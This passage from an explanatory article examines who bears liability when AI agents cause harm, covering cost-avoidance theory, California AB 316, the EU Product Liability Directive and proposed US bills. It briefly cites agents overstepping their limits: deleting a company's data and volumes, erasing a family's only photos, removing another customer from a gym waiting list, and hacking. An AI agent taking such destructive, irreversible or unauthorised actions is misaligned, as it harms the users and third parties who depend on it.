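The operators Elish described were mostly employees using equipment someone else had chosen, while many people choose to use an agent and can decide what it may open. Davidov could have moved the photos before handing over the job. Calling every user a crumple zone would ignore the decisions that only users can make, because the maker of an agent doesn't know which folder holds someone's only copy.

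In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a more practical way to divide responsibility, placing it on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions protects all its customers at once. Without it, each customer would have to discover that a program could delete a volume immediately. The maker or hosting company can usually prevent harm from hidden powers and unsafe defaults at the lowest cost, while the user is better placed to copy irreplaceable files and leave unneeded accounts disconnected.

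Both parties may be at fault for the same loss. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy elsewhere, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. Either step would have greatly reduced the damage, so one party's failure doesn't excuse the other's.

### What current law says about agents

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that American courts have few precedents for who pays when an agent causes damage, and that it's unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law instead of new safety rules, which would leave much of this to the courts. Johnson (2026) finds in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may not offer a clear-cut answer on hacking by agents either.

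California's Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants from escaping liability by saying that the AI acted autonomously. *Civil Code section 1714.46* applies this to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. Assemblymember Krell, the bill's author, cites cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), but the law's wording is broad enough to cover agents that delete files.

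The bill bars defendants from arguing that an AI system's autonomy frees them from liability. Under ordinary tort law, defendants can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an independent force broke the chain between their conduct and the harm. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an AI system's autonomy might seem to be such a force. The ban, which Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls "narrow but targeted", doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly at fault.

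The law can work for or against a user. Suppose someone in California has an agent that removes another customer from a gym's waiting list, as happened in the Australian case. If that customer sued, the user couldn't answer that the agent did it by itself, but could argue that the action was unforeseeable. (The lost place might not be worth suing over.)

If the user instead sued the agent's maker over deleted files, the maker couldn't blame the agent's autonomy either, but could argue that the user should have kept a backup. California's general negligence rule, quoted in another analysis for the California Legislature, makes an exception for harm that people bring on themselves through lack of ordinary care. Courts apply this exception by reducing the award, so a user found 40% at fault for a $10,000 loss would recover $6,000. The contract with the maker may limit the claim further or rule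 it out.

According to Inside Privacy, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it explicitly covers AI and other software. An injured person must still show that the product was defective.

The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes. A family that permanently lost its photos might have a claim, but a company in PocketOS's position couldn't claim for its booking records under these rules. If the owner can restore the data from a backup at no cost, there may be no loss to compensate. National courts can also reduce compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, which could include a user's failure to check.

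Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. It therefore does not cover any of the incidents described here. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third of member states had published draft laws, so some may miss the deadline.

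The EU had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on fault, but the European Commission withdrew it. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the politician Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left, including how to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. For an agent, those companies might include a model developer, a harness maker and a hosting service, and the user may not know whose product failed.

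In the United States, the most ambitious federal proposal on this subject is the SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, and it wouldn't override stronger state laws.

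Two other proposals date from the autumn. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a version in which operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they hadn't taken reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Developers would face the stricter standard, because "should have known" is close to the foreseeability test. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

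Some lawyers would hold developers liable whether or not they could have foreseen a failure. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that existing tort law is flexible enough to deal with agents, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Under strict liability, a developer could have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care. That would give developers a reason to look for unnoticed dangers, but it might also make them restrict useful features or charge more to cover claims.

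These American proposals mainly concern hacking and harm to third parties. A person whose own agent deletes their files would still depend largely on existing law and the contract they accepted when they signed up.
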